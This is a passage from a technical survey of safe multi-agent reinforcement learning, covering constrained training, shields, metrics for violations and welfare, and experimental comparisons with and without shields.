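The step size η is a small positive number. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

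With η = 0.1 and a starting price of 0, the robot first takes the fast route. Its cost is 3 over the budget, so the price rises by 0.3 per round. At a price of 1.2, the slow route becomes the better choice. Its cost is 1 under the budget, so the price then falls by 0.1 per round until the fast route is better again. The robot settles into one fast round in every four, which brings the average cost to the budget of 2, but no single round has that average cost. If training stops after a fast round, the robot is deployed with a policy that costs two and a half times the budget. Practical algorithms change the policy more gradually, which reduces these swings, but the final policy may still exceed a budget that was met on average over training.

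### What the multi-agent theorems assume

Policy changes that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. If both robots at the crossing currently wait, each can calculate that it would be safe to go, but they collide if both switch to going. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with an algorithm of the same name, MACPO. It updates the agents one at a time in random order, and each agent's update takes account of the earlier ones. The agents share a reward, but each can have its own costs and budgets.

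MACPO also limits how far each policy can move in one update. The limit comes from an inequality for each agent's cost:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated effect of the agent's own change + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes).

The last term is a margin for everything the estimate leaves out, including the effects of teammates' changes. If the right-hand side is within the budget, the new cost must be too. Gu and colleagues prove that when a team is updated this way, its return never falls from one iteration to the next, and every agent's expected cost stays within its budget throughout.

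The proof needs exact values for how much better or worse than average each action is in each state, and it measures each policy change by its largest value over all states. Garg and colleagues add that the first policy must already be within the budget and that the algorithm must solve each optimisation problem exactly. The margin is also very cautious. For a discount factor γ, the factor ν equals 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage or disadvantage of any action. At γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times that value, so even tiny policy changes would use up most budgets.

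The neural-network version of MACPO replaces all of this with approximations. It estimates the values from samples, averages the policy change over the states the agents visit, and treats the return and the costs as if they changed linearly. An update can therefore exceed the budget, in which case the algorithm takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering the cost. According to Garg and colleagues, constrained training offers safety guarantees in theory but not in practice, while shielding offers them in both. Shielding's guarantees still depend on the shield having a correct model.

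Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses adjustable penalties for unsafe behavior instead of strict limits on each update. It requires less computation, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee that hard constraints will be met. In simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by different agents, both algorithms started with unsafe policies and quickly learned to avoid dangerous areas almost entirely. An unconstrained algorithm, HAPPO, violated the safety limits but earned at least as much reward on every task.

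Zheng and colleagues got much worse results with the same two algorithms in their package-pushing task. They trained each method six times and tested each resulting team from 500 starting positions. The figures are for one obstacle. MAPPO is a standard multi-agent algorithm without a safety constraint.

| Training method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
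| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how blame is assigned. When the package hits an obstacle, a shared cost penalises all three robots equally, including any that were pushing in a useful direction. Their method, SafeDiSTL, calculates how much each robot's actions affected the violation and divides the cost accordingly. This requires a differentiable model of the dynamics or many extra simulator runs, so it gives up part of the advantage of learning without a model. SafeDiSTL also performs poorly on harder tasks. With three obstacles, only 17.4% of its episodes were free of violations and only 3.5% were both safe and successful, while MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided violations in 21.2%.

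The table uses a strict test, in which an episode counts as safe only if the package never touches an obstacle. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are designed for a different goal, which is to keep an average cost within a budget.

### Why a good average can hide bad runs

Suppose the budget is 50, nine episodes cost 40 each and one costs 130. The average is 49, so the constraint holds, although one episode in ten exceeds the budget by 80. The share of episodes over budget can be much higher if each exceeds it only slightly. If 99 episodes cost 50.5 each and one costs nothing, the average is just under 50, and almost every episode is over budget.

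A limit on average cost also limits how often extreme costs occur. If costs cannot be negative, at most one episode in *k* can have a cost of *k* times the budget or more. With a budget of 50, for example, no more than 10% of episodes can reach 500. That may be enough for a robot that occasionally gets too close to a shelf, but not if a cost of 500 means that someone has died.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for only about 13% as much as one at the start. Zheng and colleagues therefore do not discount costs. They also count only the worst moment of each episode, so that many harmless steps do not dilute the cost of a deep collision. But they still average these worst moments over episodes, so good episodes can mask a bad one.

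In principle, constrained training can impose the same requirement as a shield. If every violation has a positive cost and the budget is zero, a policy meets the budget only if it has no chance of a violation. Such a policy is hard to reach through training. With a zero budget, the penalty weight λ can never fall, because no cost is below the budget. It keeps rising as long as any violations occur, which can make the agents too cautious. Designers can also set the cost to 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other. The average cost is then the probability of failure, so a budget of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of failure per run. Some shields enforce the same kind of limit from the first step of training, whereas constrained training gradually adjusts a policy after observing violations.

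### Limits on the worst episodes

Another response is to limit the worst outcomes, which form the tail of the cost distribution. Kushwaha and colleagues list *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) among the measures researchers use for this. At a level of 10%, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. In the example with nine episodes at 40 and one at 130, it is 130, so a CVaR budget of 50 would reject the policy that passed when the budget applied to the overall average.

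A policy that meets the stricter budget exceeds 50 in at most 10% of episodes, and its average cost over the worst 10% is also at most 50. It can still have rare disasters. If 99 episodes cost 10 each and one costs 410, the worst ten average exactly 50. The designer can instead limit the average over the worst 1%, which is 410 in this example. But then only ten of every 1,000 training episodes count toward the estimate, and an event that happens once in 10,000 episodes will probably not occur in those 1,000. Limits on tail risk therefore come closer than limits on the average to a guarantee for every run, but they need more data the closer they get.

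### Shields learned from violations

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove both inputs that their earlier method for splitting a central shield needed, a model and a safety requirement. The agents receive only a signal when a joint action causes a violation. Each agent has a network that scores its actions between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose any action that scores above 0.5.

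At the crossing, a collision after (go, go) lowers the smaller of the two robots' scores for "go". Once that score drops below 0.5, that robot's "go" is blocked and the other robot has the right of way. As with any separate masks, this excludes one safe joint action. An additional network accounts for such cases, so that observing the excluded joint action does not unblock "go". The scores are also scaled so that each agent's best action always has a score of 1, so every agent always has an allowed action. All combinations that the masks allow are safe if the networks classify every joint action correctly, but the training does not guarantee that they will.

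Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a grid where two agents had to reach their goals and on two kitchen layouts from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They ran ten trials per task and compared the method with MAPPO, with and without an extra penalty for collisions. In every task, the learned shield eventually reached zero unsafe actions per episode. Violations before that were unavoidable because the shield learns only from violations. The paper plots them as curves but gives no totals.

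On the grid, the shield also helped agents with the task itself. Each step reduced the reward slightly and a collision ended the episode, so agents at first learned to collide immediately. The shield soon blocked this, while agents trained with the other methods had to find the better strategy by chance. In Overcooked, agents without a shield were still colliding late in training, and agents with the extra penalty learned nothing useful. Agents with the learned shield earned nearly as much reward as those without one.

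The method requires every agent to see the full state and every state to have a safe action. The cart from the previous section breaks the second condition, because it can accelerate into a state where every action leads to a crash. The shield can learn that the final action was unsafe, but not that the acceleration was. Melcer and colleagues suggest also treating actions that lead to such states as unsafe, but leave this to future work.

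A changing shield weakens the convergence guarantees that hold under a fixed shield, and it can also make training unstable. In some runs, a policy came to favour one action over the next most favoured by a factor of about 10<sup>200</sup>. When the shield then blocked that action, the next update was so large that the calculation failed. Melcer and colleagues had to limit how strongly a policy could favour any action.

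### Shields recomputed as the model improves

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a single agent starts out knowing which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. It counts outcomes as it acts, estimates a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield uses the worst-case probabilities within these ranges and allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability.

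The experiments covered five environments with 100 repetitions each. In one, the agent collected rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that could pull it in. The final policies failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. The adaptive shield lowered the average return much more, to 8.27, compared with 19.86 for the shield with true probabilities and 30.35 for no shield. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it risked slipping into an unsafe state at every step. It failed in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield.

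These results depended heavily on the shield's lookahead. In the two-road environment, a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer left the failure rate at 40.1%, the same as with no shield. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced failures from 47.1% to 1.5%, but reduced the return from 24.61 to 1.24.

The adaptive shield does not guarantee safety during training, because on one step in twenty the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Without this exception, a cautious early shield could block a safe action forever because the agent had never tried it. When the researchers limited exploration to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

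The final policy has no firm guarantee either. In an environment where an aircraft had to avoid another, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe under the default shield, despite its 5% risk threshold. The shield mostly relied on its fallback, which applies when no action meets the threshold. The agent had also collected more data on its usual route, which made that route look safer than alternatives it had hardly explored. Only one of the paper's three methods for estimating probabilities produces ranges that contain the true values with a stated confidence after a finite amount of data. It needs more data than the others, and its ranges sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find any action that met the threshold.

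The method also assumes that the probabilities stay the same while the agent learns them. If it were extended to a team, an agent's old counts would become misleading when its teammates' policies changed. Estimating the outcomes of joint actions instead would avoid this, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which also limits central shields.

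## Measuring violations, compromise, task performance and welfare

Whether a shield or a learned policy looks better can depend on the measure. One team may have fewer unsafe steps than another but a larger share of unsafe episodes, or a higher total return but a lower return for its worst-off agent. Because every measure omits something, a useful comparison includes several and keeps safety separate from performance.

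### Violations

Two simple measures of safety are

violations per step = unsafe steps ÷ all steps

share of violating episodes = episodes with at least one unsafe step ÷ all episodes.

Suppose two robot teams each run 100 episodes of 100 steps. Team A scrapes a shelf for one step in every episode. Team B scrapes a shelf for all 100 steps of one episode and has no contact in the other 99. Both teams are unsafe in 1% of steps, but the share of episodes with a violation is 100% for team A and 1% for team B. That share doesn't show how long the contact lasted.

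Papers also use "violation rate" to mean different things. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), an episode counts as a violation if it contains any safety penalty. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) and *Co2PO* (2026), it counts only if its total cost exceeds the budget. If the budget is 25 and each contact costs 1, a robot that touches a shelf 20 times in every episode has a violation rate of 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

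Severity measures describe how bad the violations are. For episodes with cost *C* and budget *d*, the ADRC paper uses

violation magnitude = average of (*C* − *d*) over the episodes that exceed the budget.

This magnitude can rise when a team becomes safer. If nine episodes exceed the budget by 1 and one exceeds it by 91, the magnitude is 10. If the team then eliminates the nine mild violations, the magnitude rises to 91. It is therefore informative only alongside the violation rate.

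The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, the CVaR of the previous section, does not have this problem. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured it for five standard constrained-training algorithms on three navigation tasks with a budget of 25. It was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget for every combination of algorithm and task they tested. One algorithm, CPO, met the budget with an average cost of 19 over all episodes, but its worst 10% averaged 139.

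The counting itself can also go wrong:

- **Counters that stop at one.** Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures was a violation. The game's own achievement flags register only the first kill of each type of creature per episode, so the researchers counted deaths directly.
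- **Short episodes.** *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that agents may learn to end episodes early, which keeps the total cost low. A robot that falls over at step 10 has little time to break a speed limit.
- **Averages over agents.** *Co2PO* averages costs over the team. If one robot in ten collides at every step, the result is the same as if each robot collided in a tenth of the steps.

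Violations during training need a separate measure. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, *C* − *d*) ÷ *d*,

where *C* is now the policy's evaluated episode cost at each point in training. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by half the budget on average. On a task with a simulated humanoid, all methods except one exceeded the budget during training, although all of them met it by the end. A table of final results would not show the difference, and it would also leave out a main advantage of a shield that is active from the first step.

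The period over which researchers count violations can have a similar effect. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often training exceeds the cost limit and how long it takes to recover, but it counts violations only after the first 30% of training. That suits a study of whether training settles down, but it would be misleading in a comparison with a shield because unshielded agents often do the most damage early in training.

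### Compromise

In network defence, the harm comes from an attacker who takes control of machines. If a network has *M* machines and an episode lasts *T* steps, then

compromise rate = machine-steps under the attacker's control ÷ (*M* × *T*).

When an attacker can take over agents, researchers count agent-steps instead of machine-steps. In a network of ten machines and an episode of 100 steps, the compromise rate is 5% whether an attacker holds one machine for 50 steps or five machines for 10 steps each. Two other measures distinguish these cases. *Spread*, the number of different machines the attacker controlled, is one in the first case and five in the second. *Time to recover*, the average number of steps from takeover to repair, is 50 in the first and 10 in the second. Researchers also have to decide how to treat machines that the defender never repairs, because leaving them out of the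 average can make a defender that misses difficult intrusions appear faster.

Defenders often act on uncertain evidence, so their mistakes matter too. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, studied CAGE 4, a simulation in which five agents defend parts of one network. Monitoring there produces both false alarms and missed intrusions, and restoring a machine makes its services temporarily unavailable. The measures they report include the fraction of clean machines, the number of times the attacker disrupted a machine, false positives and precision:

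precision of recovery = restorations of compromised machines ÷ all restorations.

A defender that constantly restores every machine could keep the compromise rate low while making the network unusable, and its low precision would show this. But a defender that restores one compromised machine and ignores twenty others has a precision of 100%, so precision needs to be read alongside the share of compromised machines that the defender restored.

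The compromise rate has two other weaknesses. It gives an office laptop the same weight as a database server, and it depends on which machines it includes. In CAGE 4, the attacker is always present in one subnetwork that the defenders cannot reach, so even a perfect defender could not bring the whole network's rate to zero.

### The shield's own record

The intervention rate is the share of steps on which a shield changes the proposed action. It can rise without hurting task performance, so a high rate does not always mean that the shield is getting in the way. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal among ten obstacles under a shield, and then changed the vehicle. When it became lighter or could accelerate harder, the shield intervened more often, but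 the vehicle did about as well or better at reaching the goal.

A low intervention rate does not show that a shield is working either, because the policy may already be very safe or the shield may be failing to detect danger. When Stolz and colleagues weakened the brakes or made the vehicle heavier without updating the shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles because the shield still used the old braking distances. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions and, with weak brakes, made it intervene more often.

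Researchers can calculate permissiveness, the share of safe actions that the shield allows, only if they know which actions are safe. They may instead report the share of actions that the shield allowed during a run, but this also depends on the agent. Heck and colleagues tested a zero-risk shield with three agents in a drone delivery task. It allowed 16% of actions for an agent trained without regard for safety, 76% for one that acted at random and 99% for one trained to be cautious. Permissiveness also counts useful and useless actions equally, so a shield can allow almost all actions and still block the one needed to complete the task.

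The cost to performance is

return lost = return without the shield − return with it.

The result can be negative, because a shield that prevents early crashes may help an agent learn. The unshielded return can also be an unfair baseline. In the gravity-well task from the previous section, the unshielded agent failed in almost every episode. The adaptive shield's loss was only about half as large when measured against the shield that knew the true probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* leaves the penalties added for training out of its reward plots. Including them could make task performance look worse than it was.

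### Performance and welfare

Measuring performance is fairly simple when all agents receive the same reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) found that all the team-game methods it covered used either the common reward or the win rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that maximising the shared reward also maximises welfare, so nobody has to decide whose return matters more.

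If the agents' interests differ, someone does have to decide. For *N* agents with returns *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>N</sub>, common measures are:

- **Sum:** *R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R*<sub>N</sub>, also known as utilitarian welfare or collective return.
- **Minimum:** the return of the worst-off agent, or egalitarian welfare.
- **Nash welfare:** the product *R*<sub>1</sub> × … × *R*<sub>N</sub>, or its *N*th root.
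- **Gini coefficient:** Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> |*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>| ÷ (2*N* × sum of returns). It is 0 when all returns are equal and rises with inequality.
- **Gini-weighted welfare:** a weighted sum of the returns, sorted from lowest to highest, in which the lowest return gets the largest weight.

Suppose two policies give four agents the following returns. The Gini weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

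| Measure | (10, 10, 10, 10) | (25, 15, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 45 |
| Minimum | 10 | 0 |
| Nash product | 10,000 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.47 |
| Gini-weighted welfare | 10 | 7 |

The unequal policy scores better on the sum and worse on every other measure. The sum does not depend on how the total is divided among the agents. The minimum reflects only the worst-off agent's return, so it would not change if the other three had 50 each. The Gini coefficient does not account for the size of the returns, so four agents with 1 point each score as well as four with 10 each.

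Gini-weighted welfare accounts for both size and distribution, but the result depends on the weights. With weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the unequal policy scores higher, 11 to 10. If the poorest agent gets all the weight, the measure becomes the minimum, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Negative returns, which are common in reinforcement learning, can make the Nash product and the Gini coefficient misleading. At the warehouse crossing, a safe passage gives the robots returns of 8 and 7, a product of 56. A collision gives each robot −31, a product of 961, so the Nash product ranks the collision higher. If robot A crosses and robot B waits until time runs out, the returns are 8 and −20. The Gini coefficient is then −1.17, which would suggest an outcome better than perfect equality, where the coefficient is 0.

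Some researchers therefore add a constant to every return before calculating Nash welfare. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use

Nash welfare = exp[(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log(1 + max(0, *R*<sub>i</sub> + *c*))] − 1,

with *c* = 5 in a game with negative returns and *c* = 0 in the others. Even with *c* = 0, the added 1 means that one agent with nothing no longer reduces the result to zero. The unequal policy in the table scores 6.1 and the equal one scores 10. A large constant can reverse the ranking. If every return in the table rises by 100, the product is about 151 million for the unequal policy and 146 million for the equal one.

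Welfare scores also depend on whether researchers average returns across episodes before or after calculating welfare. If two agents take turns earning 10 while the other earns nothing, the minimum is 0 in every episode, but each agent earns 5 on average. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging the returns first. Mohamed and colleagues also do this, to distinguish agents who take turns at a burdensome job from agents who always have to do it. Averaging is reasonable for returns because later gains can make up for earlier losses. It is harder to justify for violations because, as Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley point out, good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature that the agent harmed in another.

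Research on *social dilemmas*, in which individually profitable behaviour leaves everyone worse off, often uses four measures from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's game, agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An agent can also tag another with a beam, which removes the tagged agent from the game for 25 steps.

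| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents per step | Who receives the reward |
| Equality | 1 − Gini coefficient | Whether everyone is equally poor |
| Sustainability | Average time at which agents collect rewards | How much they collect |
| Peace | Average number of agents not removed by tagging | Whether the resource survives |

Describing the group required more than one measure. Late in training, peace fell while efficiency and sustainability rose, because tagged agents could not harvest, which gave the apples time to grow back. Equality scores are also hard to compare between groups of different sizes. If one agent takes everything, equality is 0.5 in a group of two and 0.1 in a group of ten.

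Later researchers adapted these measures to other games. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) applies the equality measure to agents' work as well as their reward, which shows whether a few agents maintain a resource that the others use. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a study of language-model agents, measures how long a shared resource lasts and how often agents take more than it can sustain.

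### Why one mixed reward cannot settle the comparison

Many benchmarks combine safety and performance in one reward, so the ranking of policies can depend on the penalty for violations. Suppose a learned policy earns a task return of 100 with one violation per episode, while a shielded policy earns 80 with 0.2 violations. With a penalty of 10 points per violation, the learned policy scores higher, 90 to 78. With a penalty of 50, the shielded policy scores higher, 70 to 50. The ranking changes at a penalty of 25.

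A reward that combines several penalties also obscures why a policy scored badly. In CAGE 4, the defenders lose points when users cannot reach services, when the attacker disrupts a critical service and when they restore a machine. The same low score could come from a successful attack or from restoring machines too often.

The reward may also omit something important. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, demonstrated this with a single defender in a simulated network of 16 machines. At each step, the reward was

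The defender's score falls by 0.1 for each compromised host beyond the first, by 1 for each compromised server, by 1 if the defender restored a machine, and by 10 if the attacker disrupted a machine.

They deliberately excluded the authentication server, the database server and the website's front-end server from this reward. They scored the protection of these servers separately with a *resilience drop*, where lower is better. This is a weighted sum of successful attacks on the servers, with a weight of 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 each for integrity and availability.

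Mujtaba and colleagues compared several ways of making the defender protect confidentiality, which depended on the authentication and database servers. One added a bonus for protective actions during training. The others, known as *policy shaping*, left the trained policy unchanged and combined it with a second policy that favoured protective actions. The defender either mixed the two policies' action probabilities in a fixed proportion or followed a hand-written rule that switched to the protective policy whenever it detected an attack on a relevant server. The results are averages over five trained agents.

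| Defender | Reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|
| Only monitors the network | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the reward alone | −588 | 0.61 |
| Trained with a small bonus | −658 | 0.28 |
| Trained with a large bonus | −723 | 0.27 |
| Equal mix of the two policies | −991 | 0.29 |
| Protective policy only | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Switches by a fixed rule | −970 | 0.28 |

The policy with the highest reward protected the three servers no better than a defender that took no defensive action. This was partly by design, since protecting them did not increase the reward. The experiment shows that a policy can earn a high reward despite a serious failure, but not how often this happens in practice.

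How often a defender followed its instructions would have been a poor measure of harm. When the goal was availability, the protective policy took a recommended action in every step and had a resilience drop of 0.09, while the policy trained with a large bonus took one in 89% of steps and had a drop of 0.01.

Plotting return against harm lets designers compare policies without choosing a penalty in advance. A policy is *Pareto-efficient* if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. In the table, the policy trained with a large bonus matches or beats the monitor, both fixed mixtures and the switching rule on both measures, so designers can discard those four whatever weight they give to safety. The choice is then between the three trained policies. The policy trained with a small bonus earns 70 fewer points of reward than the reward-only policy, but its resilience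 drop is less than half as large.

The choice was harder in a network of 46 machines with availability as the goal. The policy trained with a large bonus had a reward of −2,974 but a resilience drop of 0.48. The switching rule reduced the drop to 0.08 but had a reward of −11,206. A designer therefore has to decide how much reward to give up for the extra protection. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark based on problems such as planning and scheduling, makes this decision explicit by finding the Pareto-efficient algorithms and then showing which one scores best at each possible weighting of reward and violations.

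Researchers sometimes summarise such a plot by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region that a set of policies covers. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *LEMUR*, but warn that combining several objectives in one reward obscures the trade-off between them. Hypervolume can help compare algorithms that produce many policies, but it does not show a designer which policy to deploy.

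A plot of return against harm depends on how harm is measured. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley could not tell four training methods apart when they plotted return against average violations. They then compared three of the methods at similar returns, under a limit of one violation per episode, using only the worst tenth of episodes. In those episodes, a method that judged each episode separately averaged 1.04 violations, a Lagrangian method averaged 1.14, and a method that used a fixed weight for violations averaged 2.20.

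Comparing policies at similar returns also prevents a policy from looking safe because it has stopped doing the task. Tetteh and Fleming plotted return against the cost of the worst tenth of episodes for 17 policies on a navigation task with many hazards. Stricter constraints drove the return towards zero, but none of the policies kept the cost of their worst episodes within the budget. On two tasks in which simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods met the budget even in their worst episodes while keeping a high return. The amount of return lost to safety therefore depends on the task as well as the method.

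## Experiments in cooperative tasks, with and without a shield

Researchers can measure what a shield adds by training the same learner with and without one and comparing violations and returns. In cooperative tasks, agents under synthesised shields have avoided all collisions, as expected from the proofs, and their returns have usually been close to those of unshielded agents. But the experiments are small, and in several the shielded agents also had better information or a different learning algorithm. There is also evidence that policies trained under a shield can do badly if designers later remove it.

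### Two agents on four maps

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their central and factored shields on four grid maps. On each map, two agents had to reach separate targets without colliding. An agent gained 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent.

Another experiment used higher collision penalties instead of a shield. The agents used independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores what the other is doing. Higher penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the agents took longer to reach their targets. On two maps, they learned to avoid the penalty by no longer heading for their targets.

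The main comparison used CQ-learning, in which agents act independently except where they have detected conflicts. The results are averages over ten runs, each with 1,000 training episodes and ten test episodes.

| Map | Return, no shield | Collisions, no shield | Return, central shield | Return, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 0.4 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 0.2 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
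| MIT | 30.4 | 0.9 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 0.3 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. The central shield raised the return on three maps and lowered it slightly on the fourth, while the factored shields raised it on two and lowered it on two. The unshielded agents were fairly safe by the end of training. Their collision counts appear to be totals for all ten test episodes, because on one map independent Q-learning's average of 72.6 collisions exceeds its average of 34.8 steps per episode.

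On every map, switching between CQ-learning and independent Q-learning without a shield changed the return more than adding either kind of shield did. On the MIT map, the central shield more than doubled CQ-learning's return, but independent Q-learning scored 77.3 without a shield and had no collisions. On the other three maps, independent Q-learning had negative returns.

A second experiment used four agents, too many for a central shield, in two navigation tasks. The learner was MADDPG, a neural-network method in which each agent builds a model of the others' behaviour during training. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided an average of 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. Agents with factored shields never collided. Returns were similar in the first task, but the unshielded agents had higher returns in the second. They lost only 1 point per collision,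 so accepting frequent collisions may have produced higher returns than avoiding them.

### Decentralised shields and hidden speeds

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues used the same four maps to test shields that need no communication. They trained agents with independent Q-learning for 2.5 million steps under a central shield, a decentralised shield or no shield. Each map had one version with fixed starting positions and one with random ones, which gave eight settings. They ran each combination of setting and shield condition ten times.

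Agents never collided under either shield. With this much training, unshielded agents rarely collided either. They had no collisions in two of the eight settings, averaged less than one per 100 test episodes in three more, and averaged 12.3 in the worst setting. The average return across all eight settings was 83.8 without a shield, 82.8 with the central shield and 80.4 with the decentralised one.

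Melcer and colleagues describe these returns as comparable, and in most settings they are. With random starts, however, the decentralised shield's return was 7.5 points below that of the unshielded agents on the ISR map and 8.8 points below on the Pentagon map. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error. The decentralised shield's extra strictness where agents compete for a cell may partly explain the lower returns.

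The two collision-free test results without a shield are weaker evidence of safety than a proof. Each test covers 1,000 episodes, and agents that collide once in 1,000 episodes on average would still have no collisions in more than a third of such tests. The results also exclude any collisions during training.

In another experiment, two agents had momentum, so they could not stop or turn instantly. One agent had to move from the other's upper left to its lower right. They broke the safety requirement if they collided or drifted more than ten units apart horizontally or vertically. The learner was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. It had no memory of earlier observations. The numbers in brackets are violations per 100 test episodes.

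| What the agents observed | Start | Central shield | Decentralised shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Fixed | 70.9 (0) | 82.8 (0) | 67.8 (34.3) |
| Positions | Random | 70.8 (0) | 80.5 (0) | 33.2 (115.7) |
| Positions and speeds | Fixed | 91.6 (0) | 91.6 (0) | 90.7 (3.0) |
| Positions and speeds | Random | 94.6 (0) | 94.6 (0) | 93.7 (2.8) |

The shields made a large difference when the agents observed only positions, but the comparison was uneven because the shields could work out speeds from successive positions, which a learner without memory cannot do. When the agents could observe speeds directly, violations without a shield fell to about 3 per 100 episodes, and the difference in return fell to 0.9 points. Much of the shields' advantage in the first two rows therefore came from information that the unshielded agents lacked. Giving the unshielded learner a memory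 would have made the test fairer.

When the agents observed only positions, the stricter decentralised shield also produced higher returns than the central one. This may be because having fewer choices made coordination easier, an effect Adalat and colleagues also describe.

### Ten cars and a chemical plant

Brorholt and colleagues (2024) experimented with larger teams. Their method builds shields from guarantees between agents and needs only seconds of computation, so they could shield all nine agents in a column of ten cars. The cars had to stay as close together as possible without crashing, and the penalty for each episode was the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds.

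The shields also made a simpler training method possible. In *cascading learning*, the cars learn one at a time, starting at the front. Each car has to adapt to the car ahead, which has already finished learning. It can ignore the car behind, because that car's shield guarantees it will not cause a crash. The lowest cost with this method was 26,435, which corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres. Brorholt and colleagues observed no violations.

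For comparison, unshielded cars were trained with MAPPO, with a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step. This value was chosen by starting at 100 and doubling it until safety began to get worse. The best MAPPO policy had a cost of 16,854, or an average gap of about 19 metres, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Other MAPPO policies often had costs above 100,000, mainly because the cost included the safety penalties. Many episodes were still unsafe even after long training.

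The two groups also used different learning algorithms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the shields. Another experiment by Brorholt and colleagues comes closer to doing so. Ten agents each controlled a production unit in a chemical plant. They had to keep their tanks from overflowing or running empty while spending as little as possible on material, which they could get free from other units or buy at varying prices.

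The lowest cost was 172 with shields and cascading learning, 292 with the same shields but a single policy choosing all ten agents' actions, and 291 with unshielded MAPPO. Shielding alone therefore did not reduce the plant's running cost below that of the best unshielded policy. The reduction came from cascading learning, although that method relied on the shields' guarantees.

### Six small benchmarks

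In 2026, Adalat and colleagues tested their contract-based shields on six cooperative benchmarks with 15 algorithms or variants. They ran each combination three times for a million steps. The benchmarks, which included a warehouse, a railway and a column of cars, were all very small. None had more than three learning agents, and the railway was a seven-by-three grid.

In three of the six tasks, no decentralised shield could enforce the full requirement without assumptions about the other agents. In the warehouse, for example, an empty robot must get out of the way of one carrying a requested shelf. Whether a move clears the way can depend on what the loaded robot does in the same step. The empty robot may therefore have no action that is safe whatever the loaded robot does, which leaves it with no allowed actions.

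In Connector, a routing task, each agent may have cells reserved for its route. An agent cannot force another to leave those cells, so its own shield cannot guarantee that they stay clear. A contract solves this by requiring the other agent to keep out.

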